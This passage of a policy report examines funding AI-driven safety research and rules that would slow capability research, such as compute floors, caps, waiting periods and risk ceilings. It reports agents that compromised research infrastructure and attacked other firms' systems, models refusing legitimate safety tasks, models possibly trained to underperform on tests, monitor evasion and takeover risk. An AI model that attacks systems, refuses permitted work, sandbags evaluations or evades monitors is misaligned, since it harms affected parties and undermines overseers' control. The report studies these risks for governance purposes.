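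Having analysis ready early can also help. Political will often appears suddenly after an accident, when legislators want a bill within weeks, and a tested draft is then much more useful than one researchers have just begun. Cotra suggests that AI tools could also search for policies that many people like, which would make acting less risky for politicians.

Before assigning AI agents to a question, a funder or agency can ask the official making the decision which finding would change it. If the official can't name one, the agents would be more useful working on another question, or preparing for a time when the politics have changed.

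### One question, from brief to memo

Fist and colleagues describe the FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in July 2026 that would require developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours and say whether they involved internal use of a model. A legislative committee drafting a similar rule would have to decide which events inside a company count as incidents.

1. *The committee's staff set the question.* Their one-page brief names the decision, the date by which the committee needs an answer, and three possible definitions. It also sets tests that every definition must pass. Fist and colleagues propose suitable ones, including that a rule should not systematically disadvantage more cautious companies.
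2. *The staff choose the models.* They use two from different developers and record the exact versions and instructions. Each model works alone at first, so that neither copies the other. If the staff have confidential company records, they use a model that runs on government computers.
3. *The agents apply each definition to real cases.* These include OpenAI's discovery on July 20 that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, and Anthropic's August monitoring figures.
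4. *Other agents attack the definitions.* They play a company that wants to report as little as possible while staying within the law.
5. *The staff check the claims.* The agents label each claim in the draft as a fact, calculation, forecast or judgment. A person opens the source for every fact that affects the recommendation and reruns every calculation. At 15 minutes each, 40 such claims take ten hours. An engineer and a lawyer with no financial ties to AI companies review the judgments.
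6. *The committee decides.* The memo gives the strongest objection to its recommendation and says where the two models disagreed. Members choose a definition and record their reasons.

The third and fourth steps might produce results like these, which follow from the monitoring rates given earlier.

| Definition of an incident | Reports a month at Anthropic's rates | How a company could avoid reporting |
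|---|---|---|
| Any action that a monitor blocks | About 21,000 | Block fewer actions |
| Any case that reaches a human reviewer | About 215 | Send fewer cases to reviewers |
| Any unauthorized access to a real system | Unknown, probably few | Avoid looking for it |

Ten officials each working 160 hours a month could spend about four and a half minutes on each report under the first definition, and over seven hours under the second. Both definitions fail the test about cautious companies, because a company that monitors its agents more carefully would have to file more reports. The third definition is better on that point and covers the OpenAI case, but it gives companies a reason not to look for problems.

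The memo could therefore recommend the third definition together with a minimum standard of monitoring, and start the 72 hours when a monitor first flags the event. Otherwise a company could delay the deadline by being slow to decide that an incident had happened. The committee would still have to judge whether the extra monitoring is worth its cost.

The memo should also include a few forecasts that someone can score later, such as the number of reports in the first year if the rule passes. If a forecast is far off, the staff should rely less on that model's estimates in the next memo. The error might also mean that companies found a way around the definition.

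## Supplying AI labor to researchers outside the companies

A legislative committee, university team or nonprofit that wants AI systems to do research has to pay to run them, use donated chips or find a funder. Ajeya Cotra led technical AI safety grants at Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), one of the field's main funders. In a February 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, she argued that foundations should prepare for a time when AI labor is their largest expense.

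### From salaries to running time

More than 80% of Coefficient Giving's grant money pays salaries. Cotra thinks that within a few years AI systems might do the work better than most of the people the foundation supports, in which case most of the money should go to rented chips or API credits (prepaid use of a company's models) for much the same mix of research, policy analysis and advocacy. The foundation already buys ChatGPT subscriptions and credits for many grantees.

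She suggests that foundations track this spending separately, check whether its share rises as AI systems improve, and keep testing which parts of their grantees' work the systems can do. If the systems turned out to be very good at mathematics, for instance, a funder could shift its technical grants toward mathematical safety research, where extra money would achieve more.

Cotra expects AI labor to be most useful in a short period she calls "crunch time", when AI systems are rapidly speeding up AI research and perhaps 12 months remain before they become too powerful to control. A foundation might then want to spend billions of dollars quickly. But she doesn't think it should wait until then to start, and extra labor can speed up some work only so much. If a theory needs four insights that build on each other, a hundred agents may find each one sooner, but they still have to find them in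 order.

Funders might also hesitate. Rob Wiblin, her interviewer, imagined a foundation spending $10 billion on a false alarm with nothing to show for it, and Cotra agreed that this fear could cause delay. She also worries that AI systems could become excellent at technical safety research while still making bad mistakes in grantmaking. Funders would then have little direct experience of how useful the systems had become.

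### What $1 million buys

Chen and colleagues paid safety researchers $150 an hour, which comes to $270,000 a year for someone who works 1,800 hours. A $1 million grant therefore buys about 3.7 researcher-years. The agents in the same study used about $4 of inference an hour, so the same grant would buy 250,000 agent-hours.

Heavier use costs more. The median OpenAI researcher uses about $600 of inference a day, and the research organization averages 24.8 agent-hours per human workday. Dividing the first figure by the second gives about $24 an agent-hour, or 42,000 hours for $1 million. This estimate is rough, and the actual cost per hour is probably higher, because the calculation combines a median with an average and the heaviest users spend far more than the median.

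Neither total includes the cost of paying someone to check the results. The table shows the cost of complete runs like those of Chen and colleagues, counting 240 agent-hours, 75 hours on a training chip at an assumed $3 an hour, and the 39 hours of selective review estimated earlier.

| What $1 million buys | Researchers only | Checked runs at $4 an agent-hour | Checked runs at $24 an agent-hour |
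|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-hours | 0 | 34,000 | 20,000 |
| Researcher-years | 3.7 | 3.1 | 1.8 |
| Completed runs | 0 | 142 | 84 |
| Share spent on inference | 0% | 14% | 49% |

At the lower price, a funder gives up 0.6 researcher-years and gets 34,000 agent-hours, which is a very good trade if the agents have suitable work. But 83% of the money still goes to people, about the same share as in Coefficient Giving's grants now. Besides cheap agents, the change Cotra describes would require people to spend less time checking the agents' work, either because AI reviewers improve or because funders choose work that a program can score.

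### Whether the best models will be for sale

Cotra sees two ways outsiders could lose access to the best models. A leading company might keep its strongest system to itself and sell a weaker one just good enough to beat its rivals' products. Or it might sell the strongest system at a price few outsiders could afford. Suppose an agent-hour sells for $24 but would add $100 of value to the company's own research. If the company is short of chips, it loses $76 on every hour it sells, so an outside buyer would have to pay more than $100.

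She guesses that companies will still be selling their best models when crunch time begins. She expects the leaders to be about a month apart, so a company that withheld its best model would lose sales to rivals and face pressure from investors. She is much less certain about what happens later. If AI systems help build their successors, a company's progress may keep accelerating, and a small lead would then grow. A company far enough ahead might accept lower profits to keep its best model secret.

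In 2026, UK AISI, a government tester, had trouble getting access for a different reason. It wrote in September that, according to Anthropic, no organization outside the US had access to Anthropic's Mythos 5.1. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* cites reports that the White House had asked Anthropic and OpenAI to withhold new models from British testers until a US review was complete. By October 12, the institute was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister, still warned that a country relying on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". A small nonprofit has less influence than a government, and even a signed contract might not help it if the US government blocked the sale.

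### What to arrange beforehand

A funder could negotiate access while companies are still competing for customers. A contract might give named nonprofits each new model within a set number of days after the company's own researchers get it, at a price tied to a published rate. The funder could also pay to reserve computing capacity and let others rent it until it is needed.

Cotra suggests protecting the budget against higher AI labor prices by owning chips or shares that would gain value as those prices rise. In an invented example, a foundation sets aside $100 million for AI labor, and the price rises fivefold.

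- If it holds only cash, it can buy a fifth of the labor it planned for.
- If it put half the money into a chipmaker's shares and they tripled, it has $200 million and can buy two-fifths.
- If it spent half on chips, and they still work well, they supply half the planned labor and the remaining cash buys another tenth.

Chips are useful only with a good model to run on them, so their owner might need a deal with an AI company, Cotra notes. Without a deal, the owner could use an open-weight model, which anyone can download. The AI Security Institute found that the open-weight models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well in hacking tests as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap was six to ten months. But even a four-month gap could make a large difference during crunch time.

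Some safety philanthropy already depends on the value of AI companies. In 2025, Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, whose fortune funds much of Coefficient Giving's work, put a stake in Anthropic into a nonprofit vehicle. Forbes India's *Change agents* estimated that the stake was worth $500 million that November, which is small compared with the roughly $21 billion in Moskovitz's personal fortune and the couple's foundation. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, puts the next wave of funding at $40 billion a year and reports that it depends on two stock market listings. This money would be most plentiful when AI companies are valuable, which is probably also when AI labor is most expensive. But a fall in their share prices would cut the funding for independent research, and donors who hold those shares would lose money if the research led to strict rules.

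Foundations also need a faster way to make decisions. Grants at Cotra's foundation usually start with a junior employee and pass through two to four layers of approval, a process she doubts would suit a billion-dollar purchase of AI labor. But faster decisions can get less scrutiny. After the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in 2022, many researchers lost grants that its foundation had promised. Cotra made about 50 emergency grants in six weeks, but couldn't look into any of them very deeply.

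A foundation could do that work in advance by approving projects now and releasing the money once agents have completed a sample of the tasks well enough. A recent grant to Resolution, an alignment nonprofit founded in June 2026, is a partial model. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* lists $108 million in base funding and another $52 million that depends on hiring and compute needs. Coefficient Giving's chief executive called it the foundation's biggest grant for technical AI safety, according to Pirate Wires' *Resolution lands $160M commitment* (2026).

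Resolution combines automated alignment research with theory and was approaching 30 staff, according to *Open Thread 445*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten. If 30 researchers there used agents as heavily as OpenAI's 90th-percentile researcher, the $52 million would pay for about 11 months of inference. At the median rate, the money would last about 11 years. Because its compute needs are so hard to predict, a conditional payment makes more sense than a fixed compute budget.

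Arranging for reviewers takes longer than arranging funding. At the ratio of reviewers to agents in the earlier example of selective checking, a foundation that suddenly bought the time of 1,000 agents would need more than 1,000 reviewers. It could hire and train some of them now, and pay researchers to write the task lists and held-out tests the agents will need.

### Chips, credits, access and money

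The chipmaker Nvidia offered computing to outside researchers on October 14, 2026. CNA's *Nvidia pledges $250 million to UK AI safety research* reports that the pledge is worth $50 million a year for five years and is for testing the safety of AI agents. Nvidia says most of it will support the wider UK safety and security research community, and that its cloud partners in the country will provide the access.

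At $3 a chip-hour, $50 million a year would keep about 1,900 chips running continuously. Isambard-AI, the UK's most powerful computer, has 5,400 Nvidia superchips (NVIDIA's *How the UK Is Turning Sovereign AI Ambition Into Action*), so the pledge is a substantial addition to British research computing. It is much smaller compared with what a leading AI company uses, since 27 OpenAI researchers at the 90th percentile of usage would use about $50 million of inference a year.

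Part of Nvidia's pledge will support SOFAIR, a laboratory led by University College London. SOFAIR aims to make advanced AI cheaper by developing open-source systems for widely available hardware, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford to host new UK AI research lab*. Nvidia has restricted the compute to safety and security research, but much of SOFAIR's main work could count as capability research. Someone would have to check each project's purpose, as with a company's own safety budget.

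The Alignment Project, run by the UK's AI Security Institute, supplies money as well as compute. At its launch, it offered £5 million in Amazon cloud credits (Tech.eu, *UK’s AISI launches coalition to protect against advanced AI* (2025)). In February 2026 it awarded its first 60 grants, from a £27 million fund. More than 800 teams had applied (AI Security Institute, *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*). The institute had promised a second round for the summer, but applications are now closed. It says a similar program in 2026 is unlikely, though it expects to offer other academic grants (AI Security Institute, *The Alignment Project*).

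Credits from AI companies could be worth much more than the project's first round. TechRadar's *The UK government wants to invest £100 million in a ‘world first’* reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and other firms have committed £200 million in model credits to the UK, alongside the government's planned AI biosecurity laboratory. Credits valued at list price cost a company less than the same amount of cash, but they make the recipient dependent on the donor's models. The British government is also giving UK AISI another £120 million (The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*).

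The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that received about 27% of OpenAI, plans to give away at least $1 billion across all its causes in 2026, which is less than 1% of the value of its shares. Governance researchers can use smaller sums because they often need little compute. Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI* offered about $10 million for work on how countries other than the US and China can make AI development safer, with most grants between $100,000 and $2 million.

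| Channel | What it supplies | Who controls it | What it can't buy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's pledge | Chip time | Nvidia and its UK cloud partners | Closed models, or reviewers' time |
| Public computers such as Isambard-AI | Chip time | Governments and host universities | Closed models, or a guaranteed place in the queue |
| The Alignment Project | Money, credits and expert advice | UK AISI, with company and philanthropic funding | Models that companies won't release |
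| Companies' credits | Use of the donor's models | The donor | Salaries, or another company's models |
| Companies' access and fellowship programs | Model access, sometimes with a stipend and a mentor | The company | Independence from the company |
| Coefficient Giving and similar funders | Money | The foundation and its donors | A model that no company will sell |
| OpenAI Foundation | Money | A board that largely overlaps with OpenAI's | Clear independence from OpenAI |

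Outside researchers need a combination of money, compute and access to models. A team with only Nvidia's chips can run open-weight models but can't pay its reviewers, and money alone may not buy access to the model a team wants to study. Grants from independent funders are the most flexible because a team can spend them on salaries, chips or several companies' models. Donated compute is most useful for training and testing open models, which researchers can change and examine in ways that companies rarely allow with their own.

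### Earlier access and fewer restrictions

Differential access means giving safety researchers stronger or less restricted models before other people get them. Government testers at UK AISI already have a form of it, since companies give them models before release under voluntary agreements. Anthropic's 14-day waiting period gives its own safety staff a head start but doesn't give outsiders access.

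Early access matters because models go out of date quickly. Suppose a company releases new models 48 days apart, as Anthropic did in autumn 2026. If outside researchers need 60 days to study a model and start on its release date, they finish 12 days after its successor comes out. If they start 30 days before release, they finish 18 days before the successor comes out and could influence how the company tests it.

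Some safety work also needs models with fewer restrictions. A model that refuses to write deceptive messages can't help create examples for a deception detector, and Souly and colleagues found that some models refused legitimate safety tasks. Security work has a similar problem. In October 2026, AI models uncovered critical flaws in PHP, a programming language used across much of the web, and governments and companies took websites offline while securing them. Cotra suggests that defenders use AI systems to find and fix such weaknesses before attackers find them, which is easier if defenders get the systems first.

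The same access could help an attacker. A researcher might misuse a model, have a password stolen, or disclose a flaw before it is fixed. If each person with access has a 0.1% chance of causing a leak in any month, the chance of at least one leak over three months is about 6% with 20 people and 45% with 200.

A leak's effects depend on what people have access to. If the model runs on the company's computers, the company can cancel a stolen login within minutes. It can't recall a model that someone has copied. Researchers who need to examine a model's internal workings could send their experiments to the company and receive only the results. This would protect the model better than giving them a copy, but it would let the company see their work.

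Applicants could go through a process like this one:

1. They prove who they are and disclose their employers, funders and any financial interest in an AI company.
2. They describe the project and explain why an ordinary public model won't do. Someone studying deception, for example, might need the filter on deceptive text removed but have no reason to get help with hacking.
3. An independent panel judges the research. The company can reject an applicant only for a security reason that it gives to the panel in writing.
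4. Approved researchers work through monitored accounts that expire when the project ends. They report dangerous findings privately before they publish.

The independent panel is important because a company might otherwise turn away its critics. The Alignment Project shows that companies can help pay for research without choosing it. Expert reviewers and a separate board assessed the full proposals, and OpenAI said its contribution would not influence the process (Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund*). That process was designed to find good research, so a panel granting access to powerful models would also need security expertise. Independent researchers may struggle to pass the checks, but a university could host them and take responsibility for their accounts.

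### Whether outside work reaches the models that matter

Outside researchers can develop a good safety method and still have no effect if the leading companies don't use it. According to Business Today, OpenAI considers frontier developers uniquely placed to do research that needs advanced models and a lot of compute. The company also supports independent research, partly because outsiders can pursue ideas that don't fit any one company's plans and might still matter if today's methods stop working.

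OpenAI has an interest in this division of labor, because it leaves the company in control of most work on its models. But outside teams do face a technical difficulty, since they can't know whether a method works on a frontier model until a company tries it. Even the larger models on which Chen and colleagues confirmed their agents' methods were probably much smaller than the leading companies' best systems.

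Investigations and tests can have an effect even if a company doesn't adopt them. Redwood Research, a nonprofit, investigated the July 2026 attack by OpenAI's agents on the AI-sharing site Hugging Face. It runs on a $36 million grant, and Stan names Coefficient Giving as a funder, so independent money paid for scrutiny of a leading company's agents. Outsiders can also test any model that is on sale and give the results to customers or regulators.

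The amount of outside labor could matter too. Cotra's main worry about AI companies' safety plans is that the companies won't redirect enough AI labor to safety when it is needed. A company might have the equivalent of 100,000 very capable researchers and put only 100 of them on safety. In that case, funders who paid for another 100 outside the company would double the labor on safety, even though they could never match the company's capability research.

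Funders could make companies more likely to use the results by agreeing on terms with them before paying for a large project. For a new training method, the funder could ask a company to agree to try it on its next model and let the researchers publish whether it worked. If no company agrees, the money might be better spent on tests and governance research, which outsiders can use without a company's help.

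## Rules that governments could impose

An AI company can usually cut its safety teams' compute, or refuse to try a method that outside researchers have developed, without breaking any US law. Congress could change that with a statute, which would bind all the leading companies at once, so none would fall behind the others by complying. Most current proposals aim mainly to slow capability research. They would move very different amounts of AI labor to safety research, because a company that has to cut capability research may use the freed chips to serve customers instead.

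### Minimum shares for customers and safety research

The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August 2026, includes a detailed plan for a safety compute floor, a minimum share of a company's compute that must go to safety research. Each leading company would use at least 70% of its compute for external inference and at least 25% for safety research with published code and results. The remaining 5% could go to capability research, including training runs, experiments and the agents that work on them. The percentages are examples, and the group calls its proposals tentative.

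A company that started with Gan's split of compute, with 50% for capability research, 5% for safety research and 45% for customers, would have to cut capability research to 5%, raising safety research to 25% and customers' share to 70%. It could also meet the safety floor by donating compute to nonprofits. If it spent $20 billion a year on compute, each percentage point it donated would be worth $200 million, more than Coefficient Giving's largest grant for technical safety research.

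The customer floor lets companies keep earning revenue while they do less capability research. It also prevents them from taking all the extra safety compute from customers and leaving capability research untouched. The safety floor prevents them from giving customers all the compute they take from capability research. The AI Futures Project also suggests a cruder rule that a government could introduce sooner, which would temporarily let companies use their compute only for external inference (running models for customers). This would pause the training of stronger models, but it would also stop safety research that needs a company's chips, so it makes sense only as a stopgap.

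The government would adjust the floors after measuring how fast models, including unreleased ones, were improving. The group suggests a measure like the Epoch Capabilities Index, with some private tests that companies can't prepare for. According to thezvi in *AI #197*, OpenAI has suggested tracking perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A company might train a model to do badly on the government's tests to avoid a stricter floor. Evaluators could check for this by training the model further on AI research tasks and looking for hidden ability.

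### Publication instead of a definition of safety

A regulator enforcing an ordinary safety floor would have to decide which projects count as safety research. This would be difficult because companies know much more about their projects than the regulator does, and many projects advance both safety and capabilities. The AI Futures Project tries to avoid the problem by requiring companies to publish the research they do with their safety compute. A company could still use that compute for a capability project, but it would bear the whole expense and share the results with its competitors.

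Suppose a project uses $10 million of compute and produces a training method that would earn the company $50 million if no rival had it. If publication lets rivals adopt the method and reduces the company's gain to $5 million, the project loses money. The regulator only has to check that the company published what it did, without deciding whether the method was really for safety.

This works less well for some discoveries. A way to run models more cheaply may save the company more than it spent on the research, even if every rival saves money too. Publication also doesn't ensure that the research is good. A company could meet the floor with thousands of trivial experiments, and outside readers would have to find the few useful ones. But publication would at least let them see and criticize what the company had done.

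The AI Futures Project would start with a floor of about 5%, which would do little harm even if companies effectively spent all of it on capabilities. With Gan's elasticity of ½, raising a company's capability research from 50% to 55% would speed up that research by about 5%. Misuse of the full 25% would be much more serious once the customer floor had cut capability research to 5%. The company would then have 30% for capability research instead of 5% and could move about 2.4 times as fast as intended. The government would raise the floor only after the rules seemed to be producing safety progress without much capability progress.

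Even a 5% floor would change what companies publish, though it might not increase the amount of safety research much. By the rough estimate given earlier, Anthropic's safety work already took about 4.4% of all its compute. The group recommends testing a floor of 5–20% now, partly to work out what companies should be allowed to keep secret.

If a company had to publish all its code, its safety researchers might avoid its real training software and study a simplified version, which could make their research less useful. The AI Futures Project would therefore let companies withhold some code with prior approval, such as code that would reveal a model's design. Researchers could ask outside auditors to approve further redactions case by case. This process should also cover safety results that are dangerous to publish, such as a reliable way to get past a monitor.

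The auditors would see the full, unredacted records of the safety work and would be instructed to make sure that any capability progress became public. They would also have about as much access to the rest of the company as privileged employees, so they could check that compute listed as external inference really served outside customers. The group would consider an alternative to publication, in which auditors confirm that projects are safety research and estimate how much the company would gain from any capability insights, and the government adjusts the floor to account for those gains. This would protect more secrets, but it would require the kind of judgment that publication was meant to avoid.

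### How much the floors would slow capability research

The following calculation applies Gan's pace equation to a company that cuts capability research from 50% of its compute to 5% at the start of the takeoff period. The AI Futures Project did not make this calculation, but the last column adds the group's assumption that published safety research would advance capabilities as much as another five percentage points of compute spent on capability research.

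| | No floors | Floors, no spillover | Floors with spillover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effective share for capability research | 50% | 5% | 10% |
| Pace at a given date and capability level | 100% | 32% | 45% |
| End of the takeoff period | Month 18 | Month 33 | Month 28 |

The pace in the second column is the square root of 5/50, and the pace in the third is the square root of 10/50. A 90% cut in compute therefore reduces the pace to about a third, or to nearly half with spillover. The end dates assume that total compute doubles every six months, which partly makes up for the smaller share.

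The elasticity matters more than the exact floor. Without spillover, the company would keep 50% of its pace if the elasticity were 0.3, but only 20% if it were 0.7. In Gan's model, a fivefold increase in safety's share of compute, from 5% to 25%, would speed up learning in safety research by only 62%.

With constant percentages, most of the time gained would come while models were still relatively weak, which the AI Futures Project considers a serious drawback. The group would rather gain that time late in the takeoff period, when the risk is higher and AI systems can do more safety work. A government could raise the floors as models improve, but the rules would then be strictest just when companies had the most to gain from breaking them.

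### A later plan with a cap and disclosures

In November, *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, which Dean and Larsen wrote for the same group, proposed a cap on capability research instead of floors for the other uses. Under this proposal, companies could not publish their research instead of classifying it. They would sort their work into capability and other uses, publish the totals and have an outside auditor verify them, a system the paper calls verified compute allocation disclosures.

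The company would log the chips and time each job used, who started it, and the code and data involved. If an agent launched an experiment, the log would link the two, so that the experiment's large compute use is counted along with the agent's small use. AI systems and people would then classify the jobs. Dean and Larsen count work as capability research if it has any positive effect on capabilities, even if it also improves safety.

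The company might publish its totals every two weeks, with an error estimate and descriptions of, say, 30 randomly chosen projects that it had classified as non-capability work. Larger projects would be more likely to be sampled. Dean and Larsen would first attach these disclosures to the safety frameworks that California law requires, then move them to financial filings or another channel with stronger penalties for misreporting.

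The example mentioned earlier cuts capability work from 66% of compute to 20%. Both figures include a small amount of customer use whose output the company later trains on. Safety research is part of "non-capabilities R&D", which rises from 4% to 11%. Most of the freed compute goes to customers, whose share rises from 19% to 51%. The later plan would therefore be easier for companies to accept but could do much less for safety research. Unless the law also set a minimum for safety research, a company could obey the cap without increasing its safety budget.

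Dean and Larsen roughly estimate that a 15% cap starting in January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year. They don't expect a year to be enough to prevent an AI takeover, and would use it to set up a more lasting policy. They concede that their basic method can't reliably verify a slowdown if companies try to cheat, but argue that further checks could limit the error to about 6%.

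If that means 6% of a company's total compute, it matters much more under a tight limit than under a loose one. By Gan's equation, a company allowed 15% could reach 21% and move 18% faster than it should. A company allowed only 5%, as under the earlier floors, could reach 11% and move 48% faster.

### Limits on which models may do AI research

A government could also restrict the AI labor that companies use for capability research. The AI Futures Project suggests allowing only models that finished training at least nine months earlier to conduct or assist AI R&D. It offers this as an alternative to the compute floors, but a government could combine it with a safety floor.

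According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Dario Amodei wants Congress to require a shorter wait, of 60 to 90 days, before a model is used to help build the next one. A qualified agency could extend the wait. He compares it to a control rod in a nuclear reactor because it would slow the feedback loop and give people time to study the model. Anthropic's voluntary wait is 14 days.

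The effect depends on how much each new model improves research. The table shows how fast capability teams would work compared with those at a company that could use its newest model immediately. It is a simple calculation that comes from neither proposal, and it assumes that a company produces a new leading model every 48 days, the gap between Anthropic's public releases in autumn 2026.

| Waiting period | Each model makes teams 10% faster | 20% faster | 50% faster |
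|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 97% | 95% | 90% |
| 60 days | 89% | 80% | 61% |
| 90 days | 84% | 71% | 47% |
| Nine months | 58% | 35% | 10% |

The table somewhat overstates the slowdown, because slower research would also space out new models and leave the permitted ones less far behind. It still shows why the AI Futures Project thinks people who doubt rapid self-improvement might accept such a rule. The wait will barely matter if the doubters are right that new models will add little to research, but otherwise it will slow companies most when progress is fastest. A nine-month wait would also delay the point at which a model capable of sabotaging research could influence its successors.

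During the wait, a company could use its newest model for customers and, if the law made an exception, for safety research. As with Anthropic's own wait, this exception would give safety teams better AI labor than capability teams, but not necessarily more of it. A waiting period would therefore work better alongside a safety floor. The AI Futures Project suggests exempting only the research a company publishes under that floor, so that auditors wouldn't have to decide whether a private project was for safety.

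One reader of the AI Futures Project proposal objected that capabilities would build up during the nine months without real-world evidence about alignment. The group expects the opposite, because companies would release models to the public before using them for internal research, which would give society longer to respond. The reader also asked how regulators would determine when training ends. As with Anthropic's own rule, regulators could address this by counting the nine months from the final version and barring the use of earlier ones.

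A law that restricts how a developer uses its new model could leave outsiders free to use the model in those ways. A Chinese company, for example, could rent access to an American model on its release date and use it for capability research, while the American developer had to wait nine months to do the same. Legislators could delay public access too, but customers would then wait longer for better models.

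People who want to slow AI development disagree about whether to restrict models or compute. Evan Hubinger, the alignment researcher who inspired the AI Futures Project's safety floor, now prefers restricting companies' internal use of new models. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) write that compute caps seem about as good or slightly better. Leaving politics aside, they would combine the two, because a compute cap slows companies immediately and restricting models has longer-term benefits. If one were much more feasible, they would push for that one.

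### A ceiling on monthly risk

The AI Futures Project's preferred long-term rule would limit danger directly. The government would appoint several outside assessors with employee-level access to each company. They would estimate the probability that the company's planned work would cause an existential catastrophe over a set period, and the government would combine their estimates using the same weights for every company. Each company would have to keep its combined estimate below a ceiling, such as 1% a month.

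Suppose three assessors with equal weights put a company's risk for the next month at 0.8%, 1.2% and 1.6%. The average is 1.2%, which is too high for the company to go ahead with its plan. It could slow its training, withdraw a suspicious model from internal use, or assign AI labor to improving its monitoring. If better monitoring reduced each estimate by a quarter, the average would fall to 0.9% and the company could proceed. The company would then get permission for faster capability research by doing safety work, so it would have a reason to choose safety work that reduces danger. A fixed compute floor doesn't provide that reason, because useless safety projects count toward it as much as useful ones.

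The ceiling would encourage some choices that compute rules do not. For example, a company might use a less efficient model because people can read its reasoning more easily, or plan what to do if a training run produces a much more capable model than expected. But a monthly ceiling does little to encourage research whose benefits come years later, and the AI Futures Project admits that the ceiling may not support enough of this work. A separate safety floor could help support it.

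A risk ceiling of 1% a month would be far higher than other industries allow. The US aviation regulator allows a catastrophic failure condition at most once in a billion flight hours. The AI Futures Project based its choice of 1% on an example in which three companies race through an 18-month takeoff. In that example, the probability of an AI takeover is 75% if the companies go at full speed, and the ceiling would reduce it to about 40% while keeping the US ahead of China.

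Under a monthly ceiling on risk, the total risk grows with the length of the takeoff period. By this report's own calculation, if three companies each carried a 1% risk of causing a catastrophe every month, the chance of a catastrophe over 18 months would be 42%. If the ceiling slowed the companies so much that they needed 30 months, the chance would rise to 60%. A government could avoid this increase by giving each company a total risk allowance for the whole takeoff period, or by lowering the monthly ceiling as development slowed.

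Nobody can yet measure such risks accurately enough to tell 0.9% from 1.2%. METR's published assessment of frontier risks, which the AI Futures Project cites as a model for access, contains no numerical estimates. Companies would pressure the assessors, and a government could use their judgments to punish a company it disliked. The AI Futures Project considers compute shares harder to abuse in this way, because the same percentage would apply to everyone and a secret exception would be easier to expose. For now, assessors' estimates are better suited to deciding which plans need closer examination than to enforcing a precise ceiling.

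### Paying companies to move resources

Governments could also pay companies to move people and compute out of the riskiest research once that research crosses a risk threshold. Fist and colleagues suggest this in a plan for the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, would prepare guidelines in advance on the thresholds, the right balance between capability and safety research, and ways to move resources without putting companies out of business. CAISI could also sign contracts that subsidize compute for companies' alignment teams. IFP is not asking for the guidelines to take effect now, and it thinks capabilities might still improve much faster than they do today even after a threshold is crossed.

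A subsidy addresses the problem that a company pays for safety research while everyone benefits. Companies would also have less reason to evade a subsidy than a restriction. But they could claim money for research they would have done anyway, so CAISI would need to know how much they were spending before the subsidy began.

A serious subsidy program would also need much more money than CAISI's proposed budget. IFP wants at least $84 million a year for the whole agency. If CAISI spent all $84 million on inference, it could support about 46 researchers who used agents as heavily as OpenAI's 90th-percentile researcher. The program would need its own funding, or tax incentives large enough to compete with the revenue companies expect from capability research.

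### Ways around the rules

The most obvious way for a company to evade a cap is to relabel a training experiment as safety research. In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) propose counting doubtful work as capability research. They think wrongly including a harmless project undermines a cap less than missing a large training experiment. Small jobs can mostly be ignored because they use too little compute to matter.

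If the line is too hard to enforce, Westover and Sheffield suggest dropping the exception for narrow safety work. That would simplify the rule, but safety projects would then compete with capability projects for the same limited compute. A government that wants more safety research should keep the exception and accept more disputes, or require publication instead.

A company could also use its customers to get around the limit on capability research. It might sell compute to an outside firm that uses it to generate training data, then buy the data back and report the compute as external inference. If at least 70% of compute had to go to customers, and a tenth of that produced such data, this would add seven percentage points to the five allowed for capability research. By Gan's equation, the company could then progress about 55% faster than intended. The AI Futures Project would therefore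 ban companies from buying AI-generated data from outside or training on data from their customers. Dean and Larsen would instead count customer use as capability work when its output feeds back into training.

A company that expects a limit could also use its chips beforehand to generate a large store of training data, then train on it with its small permitted share. Under a publication rule, it could hold back results until its next model already used them. A law could have auditors record existing datasets when the limit takes effect, and could set a deadline for publication. The logs that Dean and Larsen describe would help because they list the data used in each R&D job.

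Any of these rules could fail if a company has compute that auditors don't know about. Lifland (2026) argues in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that this applies even to waiting periods, which don't mention compute. An auditor can watch every job on a company's known chips and still miss a new model doing research on rented ones. Auditors could look for hidden compute by comparing the logs with the company's chip purchases, rental payments and electricity use. The AI Futures Project thinks that harsh penalties, protected whistleblowers and interviews with staff might be enough to check compute shares, though it would prefer auditors inside the company.

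Those auditors would need a legal right to continued access. Another reader pointed out that METR's access to Anthropic is voluntary, so a company could narrow it when an audit was about to restrict training. The law gives bank examiners access that banks can't refuse. Without a similar law for AI auditors, a company could evade any of these rules by refusing the auditors access.

### What the law requires now

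As of December 2026, US law on advanced AI mainly requires disclosure. California's SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish safety frameworks that also cover models they use internally. It also protects some whistleblowers and requires quarterly summaries of catastrophic risks from internal use. New York's RAISE Act will also require published frameworks when it takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). IFP notes that neither law requires disclosures specific to automated R&D, and that neither would have required OpenAI to report the July incident in which its agents attacked other companies' systems.

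Three federal bills would add to these duties. Besides its 72-hour reporting rule, the FRONTIER Act would require developers to explain how they review risks before using a model internally and to send confidential risk summaries to the Commerce Department. The AI Incident Reporting Act, introduced in June 2026, would require reports on internal models that can greatly speed up AI research without being prompted. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, from May 2025, would strengthen protections for employees who report dangers.

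None of the provisions that IFP describes sets a minimum share for safety research. IFP's account dates from August and omits parts of the FRONTIER Act unrelated to transparency, so that bill or a later one could still set a minimum. All three bills will expire if the current Congress doesn't pass them before it ends in early January 2027, and their sponsors would then have to reintroduce them.

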